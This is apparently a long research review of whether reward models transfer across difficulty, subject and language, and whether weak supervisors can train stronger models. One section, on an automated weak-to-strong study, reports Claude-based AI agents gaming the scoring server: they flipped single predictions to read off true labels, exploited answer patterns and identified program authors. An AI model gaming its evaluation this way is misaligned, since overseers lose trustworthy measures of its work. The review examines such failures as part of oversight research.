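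The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved by 7-billion-parameter generators, all starting from the same fine-tuning on easy problems. In iterative DPO, the generator repeatedly writes new solutions and trains on pairs of them. The process reward model learned only from easy problems.

| Training | Questions | Source of rewards | Easy | Hard | All |
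|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | Easy | None | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| PPO | Easy | True answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| PPO | All | True answers | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 |
| PPO | All | Process reward model, true answers to easy questions | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Iterative DPO | Easy | Process reward model, true answers | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Iterative DPO | All | Process reward model, true answers to easy questions | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |
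| Iterative DPO | All | Process reward model, true answers to all questions | 47.9 | 12.2 | 29.2 |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that their 34.0% beats the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all levels, but that model came from another team, and the difference is five problems out of 500. The comparison within their own experiments, 34.0% against 31.2%, is fairer. Even so, 31.2% is a weak baseline, because true answers to hard questions didn't help PPO. The generator trained on easy questions alone reached 32.2%.

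Most of the improvement also came on easy problems. Compared with fine-tuning, the best PPO run solved 23 more easy problems and only three more hard ones. Iterative DPO reached the same scores without using any hard questions. When it did use them, with the easy-trained evaluator scoring the solutions, the result dropped to 29.2%. The evaluator may not have caused this drop, because adding the true answers to hard questions didn't raise the overall score. A PPO run with process rewards on easy questions only would show whether scoring hard solutions contributed anything, but that run is missing.

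The researchers also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five difficulty levels. This protects against over-optimization, but it uses known answers to hard problems, which a developer who can supervise only easy problems wouldn't have.

A repeat of the re-ranking experiment used APPS, a set of programming problems. An outcome reward model trained on introductory problems scored 16 programs for each problem, and the highest-scoring one was selected. For the 34-billion-parameter generator, this raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6.0% with a single program to 10.7%, and the share of competition problems solved from 1% to 3%. At least one of the 16 programs was correct for 18.3% of interview-level problems, so the reward model often failed to pick a correct program when there was one.

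One reason to expect evaluators to transfer further than generators is that a model can judge an answer without being able to write it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves a version of this for the log-ratio that DPO uses in place of a reward model's score. To score a correct response higher than a wrong one by $\delta$, the model only has to multiply the correct response's probability by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, or about 20 when $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.3$. A solution that started with a probability of one in a billion would still almost never be generated, but the model would score it above the wrong one. The theorem shows that such an evaluator can exist, but it doesn't show that training on easy problems will produce one.

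Solutions to hard problems may also consist of steps familiar from easier ones. The outcome reward models in the MATH experiments agreed more with process reward models than with the final answers they had trained on, which suggests they had learned to check reasoning. The difference in difficulty between level 3 and level 5 was also fairly small. Generators fine-tuned only on easy MATH problems solved 14.9% of the hard ones, slightly more than the 13.7% solved by generators fine-tuned on all levels.

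Later tests used a wider range of difficulty. *ProcessBench* (2024) found that existing process reward models generalized poorly to challenging problems. Its benchmark contains 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first mistake, if any. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) lists F1 scores for several of these models on problems ranging from school mathematics (GSM8K) to olympiad level.

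| Process reward model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |

These drops weaken the optimistic reading of the MATH results, but some of the decline would occur even if evaluators transferred perfectly, because mistakes in olympiad solutions are harder to find. Comparing these evaluators with ones trained on olympiad problems would separate the two effects. Training data also matters. One small model trained only on MATH beat a similar-sized Skywork model on the two hardest sets, though its average was slightly lower. In *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025), a model trained on 40,000 examples chosen for their uncertainty beat models trained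 on 200,000 to 500,000 automatically labeled examples.

### Other subjects and styles of reasoning

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) found that process reward models trained on mathematics did poorly on planning problems, and that some of them accepted most chains of reasoning. Accepting too much would be especially harmful in reinforcement learning, because an evaluator that accepts nearly everything has a $J$ close to zero. Adding planning problems to the training data fixed much of the weakness, even on a type of planning problem the models hadn't seen, and it also improved their judgments of mathematics.

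*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tests evaluators that check translations from ordinary language into formal logic. It uses AUROC, the chance that an evaluator scores a random correct output above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. An outcome reward model scored 0.762 on data in the style it was trained on, but only 0.509 to 0.577 on six datasets in other styles. A process reward model fell from 0.756 to below 0.6 on two of the six but did not drop much on three others. The paper's own verifier, which generates its verdict as text, did best, scoring 0.961 on data in its training style and 0.642 to 0.964 on the other datasets.

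Generating a verdict isn't enough by itself, because a simpler version of that verifier scored 0.595 on one dataset where the process reward model scored 0.774. The wrong translations in these tests were correct ones that had been deliberately altered, and these errors may be easier or harder to catch than a generator's own mistakes.

### From one language to another

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that a transferred evaluator can work as a reward, in *Reuse Your Rewards*. They trained a reward model on human ratings in one language, then used it to improve a generator that writes in another. For summarization, they trained reward models in six languages and tested every combination of reward model language and generator language, using both PPO and best-of-64. The table shows how often people preferred the improved generator's summaries to the original's,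 so 50% means no improvement.

| Reward model's language | English, best-of-$n$ | English, PPO | Spanish, best-of-$n$ | Spanish, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.0 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| English | 60.9 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 65.9 |
| Spanish | 62.6 | 58.7 | 69.0 | 62.7 |
| Russian | 51.9 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 60.6 |
| Turkish | 61.8 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 64.9 |
| Vietnamese | 52.3 | 66.2 | 61.2 | 64.7 |

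Every PPO run improved the summaries. People judged 250 summaries per run, so the standard error is about three points. The improvements are therefore real, but most of the differences between languages could be chance. Results for dialogue were mixed. With best-of-64, the win rate in English rose to 71.4% with a Spanish reward model, while the win rate in Spanish was only 52.0% with an English one. Reinforcement learning had little effect on dialogue, even when the reward model was trained in the same language.

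A reward model's accuracy on fixed outputs hardly predicted how much it improved the generator. Wu and colleagues ranked the summarization reward models by accuracy in each target language and by how much they improved the generator. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.1. On Vietnamese test data, the Vietnamese reward model did about as well as always giving the most common verdict. Yet with GPT-4 as the judge, PPO with this reward model produced the best generator in five of the six languages. Under best-of-64, the same reward model was among the worst, and it made German summaries worse than before, with a win rate of 45.2%. Whether an evaluator improves the generator can therefore depend on how the developer uses its scores.

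Reward models from another language sometimes did better than native ones. The researchers suggest that this is because a generator has trouble exploiting errors in another language. If an English reward model overrates certain English words, a generator writing in Spanish will rarely produce them. This fits the earlier finding that a generator has to come across an error by chance before it can learn to exploit it. The direct evidence is weak, because word counts explained nearly as much of the variation in a reward model's scores in other languages (63%) as in its own (65%). The runs were also too short to show whether a foreign reward model would stay safe under longer training, with only 1,000 steps of PPO for the summarizers.

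### What the successful transfers share

The clearest successes apply the same standard of quality to different text. Faithfulness means the same thing for a summary in Turkish as for one in English, and the validity of an algebra step doesn't depend on the level of the problem. The helpfulness datasets may use different standards of helpfulness, which would explain why even the original labels from one dataset were a poor guide to another.

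The underlying model also needs to have been pretrained on the new kind of material. Wu and colleagues started from models pretrained on many languages, and Sun and colleagues from one pretrained on mathematics. Their reward models could already process Vietnamese text or equations, so they only had to learn how to judge outputs.

Evaluators transfer even more easily when they can see a reference answer. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reward model compares a response with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. On two datasets outside the reward model's training data, generators trained with its rewards did better than those trained with a rule-based checker. The causal event extractor's evaluator, which also saw the reference answer, transferred to two other datasets too. Comparing a response with a reference answer depends much less on the dataset than judging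 the response alone, but it requires a known answer.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in prompts, responses and annotation, so they can't tell which difference causes the failures. Researchers could test whether annotation is the cause by having one group of annotators label pairs from both HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful under the same instructions. If evaluators then transfer well, the failures came from different standards of judgment, which better training methods won't fix. If they still fail, the cause is the prompts and responses themselves, and anchoring or more varied training data might help.

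The next step would be to train generators on the target prompts with three evaluators of the same size, one trained on source labels, one on target labels and one on labels assigned by coin flip. People would judge the outputs at several points in training. The developers should use only source data to choose when to stop training, because if they had enough trusted target labels to make that choice, they could have trained the evaluator on them.

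## Whether a strong model trained on weak labels outperforms its supervisor

When a task is too hard for people to judge reliably, developers may have no trusted labels. The best labels they can get then come from a supervisor less capable than the student, the model being trained. In most experiments, the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor, although a student that copied the labels perfectly would repeat all of the supervisor's mistakes. The student's improvement over its supervisor is often large on simple classification tasks but much smaller in reward modeling, where it would matter most for training generators.

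### Small models supervising GPT-4

Burns and colleagues ran the founding experiment, for which they introduced the performance gap recovered (PGR). They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest with about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. In each pair, they trained the smaller model on true labels for half of the training data, then had it label the other half to train the larger model. They also trained a copy of the larger model on true labels to set the performance ceiling.

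The students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, but by very different amounts.

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a text | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some pairs close in size |
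| ChatGPT reward modeling | Which of two responses people preferred | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

In reward modeling, the students missed about 90% of the improvement that human labels would have given. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to models more capable than people. They don't know why the reward modeling results were so much worse than those on the language tasks.

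Beating the supervisor doesn't prove that training on weak labels helped, because the strong model may already have been better than its supervisor. In chess, some strong models trained with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. A fair test therefore also needs the strong model's score before fine-tuning.

Passing labels through two intermediate models raised the PGR in chess, especially for the largest students. The smallest model labeled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labeled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the final student. The same procedure helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modeling.

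### A loss that lets the student disagree

Ordinary fine-tuning penalizes the student for departing from a weak label even when the student is right. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term, the confidence loss, that trains the student partly on its own predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\, f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\, \hat f_t(x)\big).$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss, $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer is yes, and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. The term $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to 1 if it exceeds a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. The researchers reset $t$ for each batch so that exactly half of the predictions rounded to 1, matching the even split of yes and no answers in their datasets. They raised $\alpha$ from 0 to its final value over the first fifth of training, so that the student could learn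 the task from the supervisor before its own predictions carried much weight in the loss. The final value was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy loss with a blended target. Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds up to 1 because it is above the threshold of 0.5. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student down toward 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its own answer.

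This loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the largest student with the smallest supervisor. The researchers tuned their methods on smaller models and only some of the datasets, so the gain for GPT-4 is unlikely to come from tuning to the test. But the loss reinforces the student's existing predictions, whether right or wrong. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students, and it lowered performance on some datasets. The batch threshold is also practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

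### Preparing a student for reward modeling

A different method improved reward modeling. Before showing the student any weak labels, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the text of the conversations and responses in the comparison data, ignoring which response people had preferred. They intended this to make the features of such text more prominent inside the model, so that the weak labels could bring out its judgment of response quality.

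This step raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model got the same preparation. Stopping training at the best point brought the PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but finding that point required true labels. Some of the responses may also have come from people or stronger models, in which case the student learned from text that a weak supervisor could not have written.

### How much students copy

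A student with enough capacity and unlimited weak labels should in theory reproduce its supervisor exactly, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0. Burns and colleagues found signs of this imitation. Students often agreed with their supervisors on more examples than the supervisors got right, so they must have shared some mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 in reward modeling and 0.15 on the language tasks.

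Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. The confidence loss further reduced students' agreement with the supervisor, mostly on examples the supervisor had got wrong.

The researchers then tested whether it matters how easily a student can predict its supervisor's errors. In one experiment, the supervisor was a simple classifier that used some of the features available to the student. The student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly and was barely more accurate. In another, the researchers flipped true labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as that supervisor's. The student became much more accurate than these labels because it could not predict the errors, which averaged out. Label accuracy was the same in both experiments, so it can't explain the difference.

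In an extreme version, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's answer and asked the student what it thought. The average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. A student that can easily predict its supervisor's answers may therefore learn only to predict them.

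### Two differences between small models and people

This result makes a disanalogy that Burns and colleagues acknowledge more of a concern. Future models will have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so they will probably be good at predicting what a person would say, including when the person is wrong. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of small language models. Future models may therefore copy human errors more readily than the students in these experiments copied their supervisors' errors.

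The other disanalogy is that the students' pretraining data probably included examples of people performing similar tasks. Simple science questions, for example, appear online with their answers. A model could not have learned superhuman abilities from human examples, and such abilities might be harder to bring out.

Burns and colleagues tested the second worry with image classifiers. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older network that classified 56.6% of images correctly. The students used features from DINO, a method that learns from images without labels.

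| Student's network | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on true labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Weak labels could thus bring out an ability that the student had never been shown. But the researchers trained only a linear classifier on fixed features, which limits the student's capacity to copy its supervisor's errors.

### Why a student can beat its labels

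*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least the student's misfit, which is its remaining error on the weak labels after training. On this account, a student that doesn't fit some of the labels has not learned some of the supervisor's mistakes.

Suppose two wordings of the same answer both deserve a score of 3. The strong model always gives them equal scores because they mean the same thing. A weak supervisor scores them 6 and 2. The strong model's closest fit to these labels is 4 for both, because the average minimizes the squared error. The table shows this case and another in which the supervisor scores them 6 and 4.

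| Supervisor's scores | Student's scores | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

All errors are mean squared errors. For the scores of 6 and 2, the supervisor's error is $(3^2 + 1^2)/2 = 5$, the misfit is $(2^2 + 2^2)/2 = 4$, and the student's error is $(1^2+1^2)/2 = 1$. The improvement is $5 - 1 = 4$, which equals the misfit.

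For the general proof, let $F$ be the true function, $W$ the supervisor's function and $S$ the student's, and let $\lVert A - B\rVert^2$ be the mean squared difference between functions $A$ and $B$.

1. Training makes $S$ the closest function to $W$ among all those the student can learn.
2. Assume that the student could learn $F$, and that it could also learn any blend of two functions it can learn. Then it could learn $S + t(F - S)$, which lies a fraction $t$ of the way from $S$ to $F$.
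3. This blend can't be closer to $W$ than $S$ is. Expanding the squares gives
$$t^2\lVert F - S\rVert^2 + 2t\,\langle F - S,\; S - W\rangle \ge 0,$$
where the angle brackets denote the average product of the two differences.
4. Dividing by $t$ and letting it shrink to zero gives $\langle F - S,\; S - W\rangle \ge 0$.
5. The supervisor's error therefore satisfies
$$\lVert F - W\rVert^2 = \lVert F - S\rVert^2 + \lVert S - W\rVert^2 + 2\langle F - S,\; S - W\rangle \ge \lVert F - S\rVert^2 + \lVert S - W\rVert^2.$$

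The last two terms are the student's error and the misfit, so the student beats its supervisor by at least the misfit.

The condition on blends, called convexity, holds when developers train only the last linear layer of a network, but generally not when they fine-tune the whole network. The proof also assumes squared error, unlimited weakly labeled data and a true function that the student can represent. Charikar and colleagues relax the last two assumptions, but this adds error terms. One of these shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy.

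Charikar and colleagues tested the theory by predicting properties of molecules, with a pretrained network as the strong model and much smaller ones as supervisors. The improvement roughly matched the misfit. They also propose subtracting each student's misfit from its supervisor's error and choosing the student with the lowest result. On a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this rule picked the best of eight students. But all eight students' errors exceeded the exact theorem's limit by 0.04 to 0.17, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions failed.

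The theorem guarantees no improvement for a student flexible enough to copy its supervisor exactly, because that student's misfit is zero. The account therefore works best when the student can represent the truth but not the supervisor's mistakes. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that stronger regularization, which discourages extreme fits, can also help by letting a student smooth out the errors of a teacher that overfitted its own labels.

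### Disagreement doesn't reveal who is right

A large misfit indicates a large gain in accuracy only if the student is the better model. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the better model supervised the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that data without true labels can't establish whether a student outperforms its supervisor. They construct two possible worlds with the same inputs, weak labels and trained student, but different true answers. The student does worse than its supervisor in one world (an error of 4.25 versus 3.25) and better in the other (8.25 versus 11.25). No amount of computation on the available data can distinguish the two worlds, but a modest number of true labels can. Li and Cai calculate how many are needed for students that learn linearly.

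A supervisor's accuracy is also a poor guide to its usefulness. Both supervisors in the table of scores have an error of 5, yet one student ends with an error of 1 and the other with 4, depending on whether the student can represent its supervisor's mistakes. If the student lacked necessary information, so that even true labels left it with an error of 2, the totals would be 3 and 6, and the second student would be worse than its supervisor. Li and Cai's example produces the same totals.

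### When supervisor and student make the same mistakes

If the student already makes the same mistakes as its supervisor, the weak labels will confirm them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much this overlap matters. Their measure builds on error consistency, which compares how often two models are right or wrong together ($c_{\text{obs}}$) with how often independent models of the same accuracy would be ($c_{\text{exp}}$):

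$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If two models are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and both be wrong on 4%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.68. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 84% of questions, $\kappa$ is $0.16/0.32 = 0.5$. The measure that Goel and colleagues use also includes the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

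They trained students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors of 1 to 3 billion, using the confidence loss. Over 12 pairs and 15 language tasks, the average accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |

The trained students beat both their supervisors and their own starting point, with a PGR of about 0.46 when calculated from the averages. Students gained more on tasks where their errors had overlapped less with their supervisors' before training. The correlation between error similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 when the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so similarity explains only about 12% of the remaining variation.

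The students also seem to have learned something from the weak labels. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this entirely to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of this accuracy could be chance, since a second ceiling model trained with a different random seed would also answer some of those questions correctly. Testing such a model would show how much the supervisor contributed.

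These correlations don't establish that shared errors cause smaller gains. The synthetic experiments by Burns and colleagues provide better evidence of causation because they varied the pattern of errors while keeping accuracy fixed, but the errors were artificial. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it likely that shared errors reduce the gains, but they don't show how large the effect is with real supervisors.

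Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If the trend continues, models may become less useful for supervising one another. But the comparison grouped models by accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the mistakes of a weak model and a much stronger one are also becoming more similar.

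The student's advantage over its supervisor can also depend on the data the supervisor labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) proves for a simplified model that this advantage can vanish when a minority group makes up a different share of that data than of the supervisor's own training data. This can happen even with unlimited weak labels.

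### A search by AI agents

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) reports a far higher performance gap recovered (PGR) on preference data than earlier work. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. Their task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including training on all the weak labels and training only on the confident ones. The best PGR they got from these methods was 0.23.

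The team then gave the problem to nine copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own computing environment, where it could propose methods, write code and train models. The agents shared their findings on a forum. They could not see the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days, 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

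Among the methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail, one with a PGR of 0.78 is a good example because it uses familiar statistics. It treats each weak label as a message that has passed through a noisy channel, with error rates that vary from one example to the next:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which response is better, A or B, using several prompts and both orders. Three prompts and two orders give six margins, each equal to $\log p(A) - \log p(B)$. Together they provide a starting probability $\pi$ that A is better.
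2. Describe each example by four features $\phi(x)$: the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, the spread of the margins, and whether the margins favor the same response as the weak label.
3. Estimate the supervisor's error rates from these features:
$$\text{TPR}(x) = \sigma(a\cdot\phi(x) + a_0), \qquad \text{FPR}(x) = \sigma(b\cdot\phi(x) + b_0).$$
The first is the chance that the supervisor picks A when A is better, and the second is the chance that it picks A when B is better. Since the truth is unknown, choose the coefficients that make the observed weak labels most probable, where the probability that the supervisor picks A is $\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$.
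4. Use Bayes' rule to combine the starting probability with the weak label. If the supervisor picked B, then
$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{\pi(1-\text{TPR})}{\pi(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR})}.$$
5. Soften the uncertain probabilities and fine-tune the student on the results in place of the weak labels.
6. Estimate the error rates again with the help of the student's predictions, recompute the probabilities and repeat. The method does two such rounds.

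Suppose the strong model gives A a 0.7 chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. If, on such examples, the supervisor picks A with probability 0.8 when A is better and 0.3 when B is better, the new probability for A is $0.14/(0.14 + 0.21) = 0.4$, a mild preference for B. If those rates are 0.55 and 0.45, the supervisor is close to guessing, and the probability for A falls only to 0.66. The supervisor's answer therefore changes the probability more where the supervisor seems reliable.

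This procedure largely elicits the strong model's own predictions and corrects them with the supervisor's. The strong model's predictions must be right more often than not because, without true labels, a strong model that is consistently wrong will make a good supervisor look unreliable. The noise model is also statistically flawed because it predicts each weak label using a feature that records whether the margins agree with that same label. Its estimated error rates may therefore differ from the supervisor's real ones.

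### How far to trust a PGR of 0.97

The agents' score overstates how well weak labels alone can work. Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions, so scores based on the true labels guided the agents' search even though the agents never saw those labels directly. The researchers concede that the test set was in effect a validation set. The best of many submissions will also score well partly by luck. A developer supervising a model on a task that nobody can judge would have no server to score the methods.

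A method found this way could still be valuable if it worked on new problems. Wen and colleagues took two methods from the chat task and tested them on judging mathematics answers and computer programs, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The top-scoring method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programs. It relied on the strong model's untrained judgments, which were much weaker on programs.

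The noisy-channel method gave no clear improvement in a larger system. The researchers tested it with Claude Sonnet 4 on data about the helpfulness of chat responses, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers attribute this to the untrained model's weak preferences between the responses. They had asked it only for a single-token choice between A and B, with no reasoning beforehand, and suspect that better questions would have drawn out stronger preferences.

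The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- They trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best and used it to train the next one.
- They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the PGR rose, which revealed the true label. They used this on the five examples they were least sure about.
- On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct.
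- On programming, they ran the programs, and they also worked out which model had written each one and how often that model's programs were correct.

Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and new ones appeared when they patched the environment. Limiting submissions stopped the abuse only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Testing on harder mathematics and programming problems didn't expose the shortcuts either, because the same patterns held there. The team chose the chat data for the main search because it was harder to game, so the tricks don't account for the whole result, but they make the exact 0.97 figure hard to interpret.

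### What would settle the question

The most informative experiment would use people as the weak supervisors. Volunteers without expertise could label medical or legal questions that specialists can already answer, and a strong model could learn from those labels. Researchers should then test the model on the questions that most volunteers got wrong in the same way. If it answers more of these correctly than it did before training, it has learned from people without copying their typical mistakes. If it answers fewer correctly, the results with small models as supervisors were too optimistic.

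Researchers could test the effect of shared errors directly by training several supervisors to the same accuracy, but with different amounts of overlap between their mistakes and the student's, and then having each label the same examples. This would separate the effect of similarity from that of accuracy, which the correlations can't fully do.

In both experiments, the researchers should fix the method, the settings and the stopping rule before anyone sees a score, and an outside group should score the predictions once. The researchers should publish the accuracy of the supervisor, the untrained student, the trained student and the ceiling model, because PGR is unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. At least one task should be reward modeling on data not used to develop the method. A PGR well above 0.3 on that task would beat what Burns and colleagues achieved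 when they didn't use true labels to decide when to stop training, but it wouldn't show that the reward model was safe to optimize against.

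## Whether a weaker model's feedback can replace human labels

When Burns and colleagues trained large models to predict human preferences from a small model's labels, the large models recovered only about a tenth of the improvement human labels would have given. But developers collect preferences mainly to train generators, and labels that produce a poor reward model may still train a generator well. A weaker model can also criticize the generator's answers, or developers can measure how training changed the weaker model and push the larger one the same way. Each of these methods still uses human labels or known answers, so the saving depends on how many it needs.

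### Preference labels from a very small model

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, to label data for generators up to a hundred times its size. Their main dataset was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which crowd workers picked the more helpful and harmless of two responses. It had 100,000 training pairs after the researchers removed long examples. The procedure had four steps:

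1. Train OPT-125M with DPO on half of the pairs, using their human labels.
2. Have it label the other half. The response with the higher DPO log-ratio wins.
3. Fine-tune a larger generator on the winning responses, then train it with DPO on the weak labels.
4. Train another copy of the generator in the same way, using the original human labels for the same pairs.

A public reward model with about 7 billion parameters then scored the generators' answers to new prompts.

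| Generator | Score with weak labels | Score with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Gemma-7B | 7.49 | 7.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.90 | 7.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.52 | 8.20 |

The weak labels gave better results every time, and also on a dataset of Reddit summaries. These results are stronger evidence that weak labels can match human labels than that they can surpass them. When Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five other random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. If the runs are independent, the difference of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.23. No people judged the outputs, but GPT-4 compared the two kinds of generator on 100 prompts and chose each about half the time. A sample that small has a margin of error of about ten percentage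 points.

Larger annotators made little difference. OPT-1.3B scored 4.78 with labels from another OPT-1.3B, 4.91 with labels from Llama-3-8B and 4.52 with labels from GPT-4. The first two annotators had trained on the same human labels as OPT-125M, while GPT-4 had only a prompt, so the lower score with GPT-4's labels is better evidence that training on the task helps than that smaller annotators are better.

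### How many labels did this save?

Splitting the data in half saves no human labels, because the weak annotator learned from 50,000 of them and the generator it competed with learned from the other 50,000. Using the annotator saves labels only when it gets a smaller share, as in the other rows of this table for OPT-1.3B.

| Human labels behind the weak annotator | Human labels behind the comparison | Score with weak labels | Score with human labels |
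|---|---|---|---|
| 6,250 | 93,750 | 4.31 | 4.37 |
| 12,500 | 87,500 | 4.72 | 4.74 |
| 25,000 | 75,000 | 4.78 | 4.69 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 4.84 | 4.63 |

In the first row, the weak annotator gets almost the same result with a fifteenth of the human labels. But the score in this experiment probably depends very little on the number of labels. In the last column, it falls from 4.63 to 4.37 when the human labels increase from 50,000 to 93,750, and more labels shouldn't make a generator worse. A generator trained directly on the 6,250 labels might therefore have done just as well as the one trained with the weak annotator, and Tao and Li needed to test this.

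The weak annotator's success is surprising because it agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. To explain this success, the researchers trained OPT-1.3B separately on the pairs where the annotator agreed with people and on those where it disagreed. They then repeated the experiment with human labels flipped at random to give the same 60.6% agreement. The generator scored 2.22 before any training.

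| Pairs used for training | Score with the weak annotator's errors | Score with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only pairs with labels that match people's | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only pairs with labels opposite to people's | 4.01 | 1.53 |

The weak annotator's errors did much less harm than random ones. Earlier experiments with verifiers found that systematic errors are usually more harmful than random ones, but the annotator's errors were concentrated on pairs of responses nearly equal in quality, where choosing the wrong one matters little. On the pairs where the annotator's choice differed from the human choice, the reward model's choice matched the annotator's 44.3% of the time.

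The last row also gives reason for caution about the generator's score, because labels that contradicted people on every pair still raised it by 1.79 points, 74% of the 2.41 points gained with human labels. Even according to the reward model, the responses those labels marked as better were worse on average. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the generator learning to write like the responses in the dataset, which elicitation would explain, and only the rest depended on which response was labeled better.

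The human labels were also a low standard to match. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) puts the agreement between annotators on HH-RLHF at about 63%. A model trained on thousands of such labels can average out some of the individual annotators' quirks, so it may well label as usefully as one crowd worker. Matching labels from careful specialists would be much harder.

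### Getting by with fewer labels

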